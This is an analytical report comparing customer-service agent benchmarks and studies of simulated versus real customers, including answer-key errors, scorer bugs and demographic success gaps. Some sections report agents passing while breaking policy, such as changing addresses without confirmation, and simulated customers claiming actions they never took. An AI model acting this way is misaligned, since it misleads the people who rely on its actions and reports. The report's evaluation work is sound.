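Anyone comparing a new score with the original should check that the test used the same 53 tasks, number of attempts, turn limit and time limit. The original stopped each task after 600 seconds, so a slow reasoning model could run out of time. Because the tasks are now public, a newer model may have seen them during training, in which case a high score would partly reflect memory rather than skill.

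### What the score leaves out

The three checks give no separate credit for recognising a case that a person should handle, which is the most important omission for a shop that keeps human representatives. An agent that transfers a difficult refund to a human without changing the order fails the task, just as it would if it refunded the wrong amount. A wrong refund usually costs a shop far more than a transfer, so an agent with a lower score could be the better choice if it transfers the cases it can't handle.

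The score also gives every failure the same weight, however serious it is. A missing invoice and a cancelled order that the customer wanted to keep each count as one failed task. To use the results, a shop would need to read the failed conversations and estimate what each mistake would have cost.

Tone doesn't affect an ECom-Bench score, so an agent can be rude to an upset customer and pass. SAGE scores both conversation quality and whether the agent follows the company's procedures. Shi and colleagues found that models often stayed polite with hostile customers while making mistakes in the procedure, so a pleasant conversation can't replace the database check. Conversation quality makes up 20% of SAGE's overall score. A shop can learn more by looking at the two parts separately, because a high conversation score can offset some procedural errors in the combined figure.

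Zhao and colleagues criticise ECom-Bench and similar tests for scoring only the final result. They prefer separate tests of whether a model understands the request, plans the right steps and chooses the right response. This criticism is only partly fair, since Wang and colleagues also compare failure rates on the three checks and classify one model's errors. But a shop can't tell from the main score whether an agent misunderstood the customer or used the wrong tool.

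ECom-Bench also doesn't measure resistance to fraud. In the price-drop example, the customer has a genuine claim and provides a screenshot as proof. An agent that believed every screenshot would do well on this task, but in a shop it would also pay people who had edited the price in theirs.

Results for appliances and furniture may not apply to other products. Huang and colleagues added 77 clothing tasks, for a total of 130. In the first round without memory, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking scored about 45% on the original tasks but 10% on clothing. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 25% to 18%, while Doubao-Seed-1.5 did about equally well on both, at 19% and 21%. The best of the three models on the original tasks was the worst on clothing, though the differences among the clothing scores may be due to chance. Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking's drop is too large to dismiss as chance.

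A language model played every customer in the test conversations, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it may not capture how people talk to a shop. The simulated customers also have no money at stake and can't return a week later to report that a refund never arrived.

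## Choosing another benchmark and checking its answer key

Several other benchmarks test work similar to ECom-Bench's, some with more tasks or newer models. The best known is τ-bench. Researchers who examined its tasks closely found some that an agent could fail by following the policy or pass by breaking it, so it is worth checking a benchmark's answer key before relying on a score.

### How τ-bench scores a retail task

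The 2024 version has 115 retail tasks, set in an invented shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent gets no partial credit on a task. To pass, it must leave the database exactly as the answer key specifies and include any required information in its messages. In Mei Davis's task, that means making only the return and telling her both savings figures.

This method works only if each task has one correct ending. Yao and colleagues wrote instructions for each simulated customer, ran an agent on the task, and revised the instructions if they allowed more than one result. They ran each retail task more than 40 times and inspected the ones the agent rarely or never solved. But they could create answer keys by copying and editing the agent's own actions, so an unnoticed mistake by the agent could end up in the key.

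### What τ²-bench and τ³-bench changed

τ²-bench appeared in June 2025 and added technical support for a telecom company. The customer has tools too, so the agent may have to talk them through a fix on their own phone. Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* explains that the developers build these tasks from small actions, such as switching on mobile data, whose results a program can check. An electronics shop that helps customers with faulty devices may learn more from this part than from the retail tasks, which stayed largely the same.

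τ³-bench followed in March 2026. Sierra's *τ³-Bench* (2026) describes a new banking test in which the agent has to search for the rules, as well as tests of voice agents. Sierra sells customer-service agents, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The project's repository, *tau2 bench*, also lists more than 75 task fixes. The developers removed incorrect expected actions, clarified ambiguous instructions, and fixed constraints that nobody could satisfy.

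The old τ-bench tasks are still available in the 2024 repository, which now has a notice saying they "are not updated", according to Future AGI's *tau bench explained*. Anyone quoting a τ-bench score should therefore name the version.

### Tasks with the wrong answer

Many of the fixes came from Cuadron and colleagues, who checked every retail and airline task by hand. In one retail task, the answer key called for exchanging an item for itself, but the policy requires a different option of the same product, so an agent that followed the policy could not pass.

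Other tasks had unclear instructions. One customer wanted to pay with "the credit card" but had two on file, and only one was correct in the answer key. A good agent would ask which card to use, but the simulated customer could not know which one was correct. Cuadron and colleagues found that 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail.

In one airline task, the answer key wrongly included a $150 certificate for a customer whose flight was delayed. The policy allowed this compensation only after the customer changed or cancelled the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither. An agent that followed the policy therefore failed the task, even though an agent that issued the certificate could pass.

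Cuadron and colleagues estimated that such errors limited scores to about 92% on retail and 70% on airline tasks. They then ran the same models on the original and corrected tasks:

| Model | Retail, original | Retail, corrected | Airline, original | Airline, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.1% | 81.4% | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.3% | 82.3% | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 64.3% | 66.9% | 49.3% | 58.5% |

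GPT-5 came last on the original airline tasks and first on the corrected ones. On retail, it fell behind Claude Sonnet 4 by less than a point. The corrections also gave the simulated customers more detailed instructions, which may have made some tasks easier as well as fairer.

Princeton HAL, an academic leaderboard for agents, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks and offers a version with the other 26.

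Faulty tasks do not always change how agents rank. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on computer work. Fixing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but hardly changed the order of the 19 agents. A flawed benchmark may therefore still help a shop choose between two models, even if it gives a poor estimate of how often either one succeeds.

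The scoring program can also be wrong when the answer key is right. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audits nine benchmarks that test whether models apply written rules. None is about online shopping, but similar errors could easily occur in a test of refunds. One scorer deleted decimal points before reading an amount, so it read $259,487.13 as $25,948,713. Rescoring the same answers with a corrected scorer raised the share accepted by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

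Another scorer was too lenient. The agent had to tell managers what their equipment would cost and whether the budget would cover it. The scorer gave full credit to messages with the right total even if they were wrong about the budget.

### Current retail scores

GPT-4o solved about 61% of the retail tasks in 2024. As of August 20, 2026, the highest score listed in AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* was 91.9%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to LLM Reference's *tau-bench*, Meta reported in an October 2026 technical report that its model Muse Glimmer scored 87.1%, averaged over four runs of 110 retail tasks.

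The gap between these two scores equals about five tasks. If each score comes from a single run, the Wilson intervals are about 85% to 96% for Claude Opus 4.6 (assuming 114 tasks) and 80% to 92% for Muse Glimmer, so chance could explain the gap. The tests may also have used different versions of the tasks or different simulated customers.

LLM Stats' *Tau2 Retail* lists Claude Opus 4.6's 91.9% as a τ²-bench score. Cuadron and colleagues found that τ²-bench still had the retail errors that limited scores to about 92%. If Claude Opus 4.6 was tested on the uncorrected tasks, its score was almost as high as those errors allowed. On fully corrected tasks, the same score would mean that it failed about nine tasks through its own mistakes.

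High averages also hide a lack of consistency. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, ran three models four times on each of τ²-bench's 114 retail tasks:

| Model | Average success rate | Solved in all four attempts (pass^4) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.4% | 77.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.5% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 82.9% | 64.0% |

GPT-5.2 was only 5.5 points behind Claude Opus 4.5 on average, but 13.2 points behind on consistency.

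The airline tasks now barely separate the leading models. A September 2026 leaderboard, *tau2 bench airline*, put Claude Fable 5 first with 80.2%, at $0.92 per task. Ling 3.1 Flash came second with 79.3%, at about $0.03 per task. Such a small difference would not justify paying 30 times as much, but harder tasks might show a larger gap.

Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) created harder tasks by starting with a sequence of tool calls and then writing a customer request that required it, the reverse of the usual method. Gemini 3 Flash scored 88% on the existing retail tasks but 49% on the new ones, which were set in the same invented shop. A retail score near 90% is therefore weak evidence that an agent can handle requests that need unusual combinations of tools. The new tasks' answer keys also need checking, since errors in them could account for some of the failures.

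### When the agent has to find the rules

In τ-bench's retail tasks, the agent receives the whole policy at the start. τ³-bench's banking test instead has 698 documents totaling about 195,000 tokens (words or parts of words). To handle a disputed payment, for example, the agent might have to find the right dispute rule, freeze the card, open the dispute and issue a temporary credit, in that order.

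Many of the tools are also hidden. The agent must find them in the documents and unlock them before using them, according to the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which has its own version of the test.

When the test was released in March 2026, the best model, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, solved about 25% of the banking tasks. It still solved only about 40% when Sierra's researchers gave it exactly the documents it needed. Better search would therefore have fixed only part of the problem, since the model also had to understand the rules and carry out the right actions. Newer models would probably do better.

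The banking score is not entirely comparable with the 91.9% on retail, because the two tests differ in more than the number of documents. But a shop whose rules are spread over help pages, supplier contracts and old emails should give the banking score more weight. It could also make the agent's task easier by collecting the rules in one short policy before launch.

Agents score lower by voice than by text, so a shop that wants one to answer the telephone needs to see the voice scores separately. On Sierra's tests, voice agents solved 31–51% of tasks under ideal conditions and 26–38% with accents, noise and interruptions. Text agents that reason before replying solved about 85%. Identity checks were the main obstacle for voice agents, because an agent that mishears one letter of an email address can't find the customer's account. Barres, a developer of the benchmark, reported in May 2026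 that voice agents had nearly caught up with text models that don't reason.

### Full marks despite broken rules

Palumbo and colleagues audited 1,368 τ²-bench retail trials to measure how often agents got full marks despite breaking either of two policy rules. Under these rules, the agent must verify the customer's identity before looking up product data, and must make any address change before changing the items in an order.

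| Violation | Trials | Trials with full marks |
|---|---|---|
| Opened product data before verifying the customer | 17 | 13 |
| Changed the address after the items, in a later step | 3 | 3 |
| Changed the address after the items, in the same batch of calls | 8 | 6 |

The agents got full marks for the address changes because the shop's software accepted them in either order and the final records were the same. In two other trials with full marks, the agent changed an address without asking the customer to confirm it.

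Opening product data too early probably harmed nobody, since that data is usually public, but an unconfirmed address change could send a parcel to the wrong house. The early lookups occurred in only 1.2% of trials, so they did little to inflate the scores. Agents more often broke the policy's ban on making several tool calls at once. They did this in about a fifth of the turns in which they called a tool, and the benchmark did not score it.

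The audit covered only a small part of the policy. In another 1,368 trials, the researchers used code to check each call against several dozen rules. The code blocked at least one call in 131 trials. The blocked calls included 24 with problems over where a refund should go and 27 without the required confirmation. The final-state check would have caught some of these violations, but a shop can't tell how many from the score alone.

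### Scoring the outcome and the process separately

*CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives each conversation two verdicts, one for the result and one for how the agent reached it. Suppose two agents file the same bank dispute, but only one tells the customer that the bank needs written confirmation and where to send it. Both have the right final record, but the one that didn't tell the customer this fails the process check.

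CXBench has 120 tasks, 20 each from banking, telecoms, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. It uses 53 rule cards, based on regulations, that each specify what evidence of compliance to look for in the conversation. Code checks requirements such as the order of steps, and a language model judges whether the agent's wording meets the other requirements.

Across seven models and 840 runs, agents achieved the right result in 69.3% of conversations, but they both achieved it and followed the required steps in only 13.8%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got the right result in 77.5% of conversations, compared with 64.2% for GPT-5.4, but passed both checks in only 13.3%, compared with 20.8%. A shop that looked only at results would therefore choose DeepSeek-V4-Flash over GPT-5.4, even though it skipped required steps more often.

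The 13.8% partly reflects a strict standard, since failing even one minor requirement means failing the whole process check. The language model judge also makes mistakes. A human expert reviewed 120 conversations and agreed with the judge on 88%. The published figures imply that the judge passed 33 of these conversations and the expert only 27, so the judge does not seem too harsh overall. But the researchers had used the same conversations to develop the judge, so the agreement is weaker evidence of its accuracy.

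The choice of rules can greatly change a process score. By default, the agent prepares a request and the software submits it after the customer confirms. When GPT-5.4 could submit requests itself, the number of conversations that passed both checks fell from 25 to one. But some of the checks were about who submitted the request, and without them, 22 of the same conversations passed.

None of the tasks come from retail, so the scores don't transfer to a shop. A shop could still use the same method, checking separately whether a refund was correct and whether the agent told the customer about return postage before asking for confirmation.

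### Scoring every step in order

JourneyBench tests whether an agent follows a set procedure. In *Beyond IVR*, Balaji, Mishra and colleagues (2026) represent each procedure as a chart of steps and conditions, then generate conversations that take different paths through it. Of the 703 conversations, 232 are in e-commerce. A language model drafted the charts, and the researchers kept only those that all five contact-centre workers on the review panel approved.

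If the agent leaves out a tool call, adds one or makes the calls in the wrong order, it scores zero for the conversation. Otherwise, its score is the share of values it filled in correctly. In some conversations, a tool fails or the customer cannot provide a necessary detail, and the agent has to stop at the right point.

The researchers compared two designs. One gives the model the whole procedure at once, and the other uses software to give it only the current step and the tools for that step. The e-commerce scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

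| Model | Whole procedure | One step at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.617 | 0.730 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.502 | 0.679 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.359 | 0.593 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.360 | 0.432 |

GPT-4o mini, a smaller and cheaper model, scored higher when given one step of the procedure at a time than GPT-4o did when given the whole procedure. GPT-4o itself did better with one step at a time only when something went wrong. Across all three industries, it scored 0.87 with either design when every tool worked and the customer had all the details. When a tool failed, it scored 0.51 with the whole procedure and 0.86 with one step at a time.

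These models are old, and newer ones may follow a long procedure better. The 232 e-commerce conversations also all come from a single chart, which limits their variety. The scoring is harsh on extra calls, since an unnecessary second look at an order gets the same zero as an unauthorised refund, although the SABER study found that extra lookups do little harm. Strict scoring makes more sense for steps that must come in a fixed order, such as checking identity before changing an address.

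### Testing the parts of the job

EComStage, from the Chinese social media and shopping company Xiaohongshu, has no full conversations between an agent and a customer. Instead, Zhao and colleagues divide 4,804 samples among seven tasks in three stages:

- Perception: rewriting an unclear question, matching it to a list, recognising what the customer wants, and detecting a merchant's negative attitude.
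- Planning: choosing the right procedure for a merchant's problem.
- Action: choosing a solution, and answering a question from reference text.

The best of the 33 models, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct, averaged 85.6. Most models did very well at matching questions, where GPT-4o scored 97.8%, but they differed more in choosing a solution, where Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct scored 94.3%, GPT-4o 79.5% and DeepSeek-R1 66.7%. A shop that mainly needs an agent to settle complaints would not see this difference in an average.

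Testing each step separately can also make the whole job look easier than it is. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 84.2, with 90.4% for recognising what the customer wants, 88.4% for choosing a procedure and 74.7% for choosing a solution. If a request needed all three and the errors were independent, the model would get all three right about 60% of the time.

For the two EComStage tasks with written answers, the score measures how close the answer's meaning is to a reference answer's. This is a weak check for refunds, since "you can return this within seven days" and "you can return this within 30 days" are similar sentences. EComStage is most useful for choosing a model for one narrow job, such as sorting incoming messages.

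### Checking an answer key

As with ECom-Bench, a shop should first check how the developer ran the test and whether the agent could have seen the tasks beforehand. Princeton HAL removed some airline results in December 2025 because examples from the test had leaked into an agent's prompt.

The next step is to read some of the tasks. The ones that every strong model fails are a good place to start, because a wrong answer key would explain the failures. Some that the agent passed are also worth reading, because a wrong key can mark a mistake as correct, as the $150 certificate shows.

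Two experienced representatives could then solve 20 randomly chosen tasks, using the policy but not the answer key. If they agree with each other and disagree with the key, the key is probably wrong or the policy is unclear. Twenty tasks are enough to expose a bad benchmark but too few to prove that one is good, because even if the representatives find no errors, the Wilson interval for the share of all tasks with errors extends to about 16%.

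### Which benchmark tests what

The corrected retail tasks in τ³-bench are the best starting point for ordinary returns and order changes. ECom-Bench and Mix-ECom are more relevant to shops that receive many photos, but Zhao and colleagues noted in January 2026 that Mix-ECom's data was not yet public. DRIP-R and ServiceBench cover refunds and complaints that need judgement.

Escalation is the biggest gap. *Tau3 Bench*, a guide to the τ³-bench code, lists 32 telecom tasks that the agent can't fix and should transfer to a human. Most of the other tests in the table don't score escalation separately.

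| Benchmark | Type of task | Write actions | Order of steps scored | Images | Repeated trials | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-bench retail | Order changes, cancellations, returns and exchanges | Yes | No | No | Yes | Possible, but no separate score |
| τ³-bench telecom | Technical support | Yes, by agent and customer | No | No | Yes | 32 tasks should end in a transfer |
| τ³-bench banking | Account problems, with rules in 698 documents | Yes | No | No | Yes | No separate score |
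| ECom-Bench | Problems with appliances and furniture | Yes | No | In 18 of 53 tasks | Yes | No separate score |
| Mix-ECom | Pre-purchase questions, logistics and after-sales | In 41.7% of test tasks | No | Yes | Apparently not | Unnecessary transfers can fail a task |
| JourneyBench | Set procedures in e-commerce, loans and telecoms | Tool calls with prepared responses | Yes | No | No | No separate score |
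| CXBench | Requests in six regulated industries | Yes, normally submitted by software | Yes, where a rule requires it | No | No | No separate score |
| EComStage | Seven separate language tasks | No | No | No separate test | No | No separate score |

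## Simulated customers compared with real ones

In most of the tests described so far, a language model plays the customer. Two 2026 studies had people play the customer in the same kind of tasks. Agents usually did worse with people than with simulated customers, and much worse with some groups of people than with others.

### Why tests use a language model as the customer

A fixed list of customer messages can't test an agent, because what a customer writes depends on what the agent has just said. Having people play the customer is slow and expensive. A language model can play the customer in hundreds of conversations overnight, and no real customer loses money if the agent makes a mistake. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports that a batch of 100 simulated conversations at the Brazilian bank Nubank takes less than ten minutes on average.

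In τ-bench and its successors, the simulated customer has private instructions containing a goal and a few facts, which the agent is supposed to draw out by asking. The test becomes easier if the customer reveals them all in the first message. In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, but only the thermostat if the shop has no suitable keyboard. A simulated customer who mentions this fallback immediately gives away the solution to a problem that the agent should have discovered and explained.

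Simulated customers who overshare can also hide an agent's faults. *VISTA* (Lu, Shea and colleagues, 2026) tested a shopping agent on the same return request with two simulators. One simulated customer gave only the order number when the agent asked for it, and the agent wrongly concluded that the order did not exist. The other added account details the agent hadn't asked for, so the return succeeded.

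Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, measured how often simulated customers break their instructions. They kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks. The results for the 114 retail tasks were:

| Model playing the customer | Tasks the agent solved | Conversations in which the customer followed every instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 88.6% | 92.9% |
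| Qwen3.6-35B | 86.0% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemma 31B | 76.3% | 88.6% |
| Gemma 26B | 72.8% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 71.9% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 58.8% | 71.7% |

The same agent solved 101 tasks when one model played the customer and 67 when another did. Each pairing of agent and customer ran every task only once, so some of the difference is chance, but it is far larger than the differences between the leading agents on these tasks. A retail score therefore means little unless readers know which model played the customer.

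Researchers can't identify faulty simulators from the agent's score. As the simulated customer, Qwen3.6-35B broke its instructions in about a third of retail conversations, yet the agent did about as well with it as with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across all 375 tasks, the most common fault was giving information too early, which lowered the agent's success rate by only about 4 percentage points on average. Stopping early or abandoning the goal was much rarer but lowered the rate by about 52 points. Nearly a quarter of the agent's successes came from conversations where the simulated customer broke at least one instruction.

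Some simulated customers also made things up. In a telecom task, one said it had turned off airplane mode on its phone but hadn't made the tool call to do so, and the agent still passed.

These scores measure how well simulated customers follow the benchmark's rules, not how realistic they are. A real customer may well put an order number in the first message, which would break the benchmark's rule. The grading also has gaps, because the same model wrote and applied the criteria. A separate check of the telecom conversations found 54 in which the simulated customer had skipped a required action, and 23 of these had passed every criterion.

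### The same tasks with people in four countries

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran all 115 τ-bench retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and each of four models as the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% to 75.9%, depending on the customer model. They then chose 18 of the tasks and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria to play the customer. Most groups had about 40 participants, who each completed four tasks with the same GPT-4o agent.

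With American participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. These figures are not comparable with the 67.0–75.9%, because the 18 tasks were harder on average than the full set. On these 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% with American participants overall.

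| Participants | Age | Success | Average gap from simulation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, Standard American English | 35–54 | 52.2% | 11.3 |
| US, Standard American English | 55+ | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 35–54 | 39.9% | 21.6 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 55+ | 33.4% | 20.5 |
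| India | 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya | 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

To calculate the last column, the researchers sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty and compared success with people and with simulated customers at each level:

average gap = Σ wᵢ × |success with people − success with simulated customers|

Here wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at level i. The formula ignores the direction of each difference, so overstating success on one level can't cancel out understating it on another. For the same reason, chance alone produces a gap of several points in a small group. Only 22 people over 55 spoke African American Vernacular English, which leaves about 15 conversations per level.

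The difference between the two American groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people over 55, at nearly 19 points. The differences between countries were not significant.

The cause is less clear because the study included only White speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE), and other differences between the groups may have contributed. The agent used a wrong value in a tool call in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% of those with Standard American English speakers, which suggests that it misread AAVE speakers' messages more often or that their messages were less precise.

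Other research suggests that wording may matter. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) found in *Lost in Translation* that 34 open-weight models gave worse answers to requests in less fluent English. In *Lost in the Request* (2026), email agents did worse on all three benchmarks when requests used grammar from various English dialects. Those requests contained as many dialect features as possible, so ordinary messages probably have a smaller effect.

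An 11-point gap means 112 more failures per 1,000 customers in one group than in the other. A single overall success rate would not show this difference, and neither would a simulator that writes every message in the same polished English.

Conversations with real and simulated customers also fail for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the customer alone in 62.2% of the human conversations and the agent alone in 24.5%, compared with 40.0% and 48.9% of the simulated ones. A shop that tests only with simulated customers may therefore spend its time on the agent's tool calls and neglect how the agent handles unclear or incomplete requests.

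### A larger study with 31 simulators

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer in all 165 original τ-bench retail and airline tasks. Three people attempted each task. GPT-5.2 was the agent, and 31 language models played the same customers for comparison.

The researchers gave each model a likeness score from 0 to 100. It is the average of six parts, which cover style, how the customer gives information, how they ask for clarification, how they react to errors, how often the agent succeeds with them, and how they rate it afterwards. For each measure of behaviour, the score is:

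likeness = 100 × 2 × (smaller value) / (sum of both values)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained polite words, compared with 15.3% of people's, so its likeness score for politeness is 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. Very short messages made up 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 29.0% of people's, so its likeness score for them is only about 7.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 overall. People scored 92.7 when the researchers compared separate groups of participants. More capable models weren't reliably better at simulating customers. GPT-5, for instance, scored 72.4, behind the older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7.

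In one retail task, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and zip code. The human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and later wasn't sure which order it was. GPT-4o, playing the customer, gave the same details in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and thanked the agent at the end. It sent three messages, compared with the human's eight.

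The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models playing the customer, up to 77.8% of the time. Its success rate was lower with four models trained to imitate people, but those models also had low likeness scores. Zhou and colleagues think these models had trouble following the task instructions, so a lower success rate doesn't prove that a simulator is realistic.

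### When customers disagree with the score

Participants in the larger study also rated the agent after each conversation, and their ratings were only weakly related to the benchmark's score. They considered the conversation successful in 70.6% of the cases that τ-bench counted as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of the cases it counted as successes. The association between their judgments and the benchmark's was 0.168, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Ratings of efficiency, smoothness and willingness to use the agent again were also nearly the same for passes and failures.

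When customers and the benchmark disagree, either can be wrong. A participant can't see the database, so a refund to the wrong card looks like a success. A customer may also be unhappy with a correct refusal. On the benchmark's side, some of the recorded failures may come from faulty answer keys in the old tasks. A shop needs both the database check and the customer's opinion, since each catches problems that the other misses.

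A language model is a poor source for people's opinions of an agent. When GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey, it rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by about 55% of the scale, and its answers expressed more willingness to use the agent again. It was slightly stricter than people in judging whether the agent had completed the task.

### Does simulation flatter the agent?

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation understates agents' success on the hardest tasks and overstates it on moderately difficult ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulation overstates success overall.

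| | Seshadri and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 |
| Tasks | 18 retail | 115 retail, 50 airline |
| Success with US participants | 45.2% | 63.6% |
| Success with simulated customers | 50.0% | Up to 77.8% |

Much of the apparent conflict comes from how the first study sorted its tasks. It ran each task five times with a simulated customer and put those that failed every time in the 0% group. People then succeeded on 30.8% of attempts at these tasks. Their success rate could not have been lower than 0%, so any difference in this group had to make simulation look too pessimistic.

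Chance makes the problem worse. A task that a simulated customer completes 20% of the time has about a 33% chance of failing five times in a row. Some tasks in the 0% group would probably have scored higher if the researchers had run the simulation again. The group of tasks that succeeded all five times has the opposite bias, because people could not do better than 100%.

The 60% group is more informative because people could have scored higher or lower. They scored 39.0%, which supports the view that simulation overstates the agent's performance, but the group contains only three tasks.

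Averaged over all 18 tasks, the first study's results weakly support the second's. When Seshadri and colleagues changed the simulated customer's instructions in several ways, the success rate ranged from 46.7% to 55.6%. With real people as customers it was 45.2%, just below that range, so the overall gap between simulated and real customers is no larger than the effect of rewording a prompt.

The second study is better evidence that simulation inflates success, because it covers every task and many simulators. But the 77.8% is the highest of 31 results, so it exaggerates the typical gap. A shop can't use either study to work out how many points to subtract from a simulated score, because that depends on the agent, the tasks and the model simulating the customer.

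### What paid role-players leave out

The participants in both studies were acting as customers, with written instructions and a goal someone else had chosen. They lost nothing if the agent sent the refund to the wrong card. Seshadri and colleagues also supplied the opening line, which contained the customer's email address. A real customer may have forgotten which address they used, or may not know what the policy allows them to ask for.

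Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to check whether participants had played their roles properly, and kept only the conversations that passed. This makes sense in an experiment, but a shop can't discard customers who ignore the agent's questions. The filter probably raised the human success rate, so the true gap is probably larger than the study suggests.

The most important customer behavior missing from simulations is giving up. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) used 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a language model the first part of a conversation, asked it to write the customer's next message, and compared it with the customer's actual message.

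The model imitated eventual buyers fairly well, but it made customers who never paid too receptive. Among these non-buyers, 25.1% of real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones, and 21.9% of real messages seemed to be considering a purchase, compared with 40.1% of simulated ones. Where one real customer wrote "Busy", the simulated customer asked about the price. Telling the model that it could lose interest made it more resistant when imitating any customer, including those who went on to buy.

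Another language model classified the messages, and matchmaking differs greatly from handling returns, but the same weakness could easily affect a customer-service test. Suppose an agent asks eight questions before it refunds $12. A simulated customer answers all eight and the agent passes, while many real customers would give up after the third. The shop would record those abandoned conversations as "contained" because they never reached a human agent.

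### Telling the model to act more naturally

One remedy is to instruct the simulated customer to be less polite, less patient or less clear, and ECom-Bench's personas do something similar. This can make the messages look more human but may make the simulated customer worse at its task.

*CustomerSim* (Pruksachatkun, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave models 360 shopper profiles with preferences and dealbreakers, then had them talk to a sales agent. A simulated shopper made the right decision if it chose a suitable product the agent had recommended, or left when the agent had recommended nothing suitable. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6, made the right decision 73.1% of the time. Models often accepted products that their profiles' dealbreakers ruled out, and the agent's tone influenced them.

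Prompting Gemma 3, a small Google model, to write more like a person reduced the number of requirements in its first message from 5.2 to 1.8, compared with 3.0 for people. But its share of right decisions also fell, from 41.7% to 24.9%. Training it on example conversations and then rewarding good decisions raised that share to 65.2%, though its language stayed unnaturally complete. The benchmark covers shopping before a purchase, but an overly agreeable simulated customer would also distort a test of complaint handling, because it might accept a $10 voucher for a ruined sofa.

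Zhou and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a 50-task test. They told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back. Polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. The overall score for likeness to humans fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

A change to the simulation can also improve the match with one group of real customers while worsening it for another. When Seshadri and colleagues limited polite words, the simulation matched speakers of African American Vernacular English and participants in India and Kenya more closely, but speakers of Standard American English and participants in Nigeria less closely. Giving the simulated customer a local name and city shrank the gap for India by 7.9 points and widened it for Kenya by 8.6.

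### Checking a simulator before trusting it

Before a shop uses simulated customers to choose or change an agent, it should check them against its own customers:

1. Read at least 50 simulated conversations beside the customer's private instructions. Mark every invented fact, early disclosure and early ending, including in conversations that the agent passed, and note which ones changed the result. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, used the share of conversations with such result-changing errors to choose its simulator. It also tried the candidates with a weak agent, since a customer who behaves well with a good agent may not do so with a bad one.

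2. Compare the simulated conversations with real ones for the same kind of request. Useful measures include the length of messages, the facts in the first message, and how often customers correct themselves or leave. At Nubank, 89.0% of real conversations contained at most 50 words from the customer, compared with 22.4% of simulated ones. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026) lists 14 customer behaviours that a shop could look for, such as giving a wrong date and then correcting it, or repeatedly asking for a person.

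3. Test whether the simulator can reproduce a result that the shop already knows. Alcobaça and colleagues ran four earlier versions of Nubank's card-delivery agent with simulated customers. Their simulator identified the best and worst versions but swapped the two in the middle, while a simpler one ranked the best version last. A random order would get both ends right one time in 12, so four versions are only modest evidence.

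4. Have a second model, preferably from another developer, play the customer. If the better agent changes with the customer, the simulation can't settle which one to use.

5. Ask people to complete a sample of the tasks with each agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend including both easy and hard tasks and checking whether the agents still rank in the same order. The shop should judge difficulty by something like the number of write actions, because sorting by simulated success would repeat the problem with the 0% group.

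6. Include people who write in the ways the shop's customers do, and report success separately for each group. Detecting a gap like the one between 50.6% and 39.4% takes about 300 conversations per group for an 80% chance of success, and more if the same people and tasks recur. A smaller sample can't measure the gap, but reading the failures may still reveal which messages the agent misunderstands.

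7. Keep some real conversations out of the simulator's instructions and training, and use them for the final check. Repeat the check whenever the model or its instructions change.

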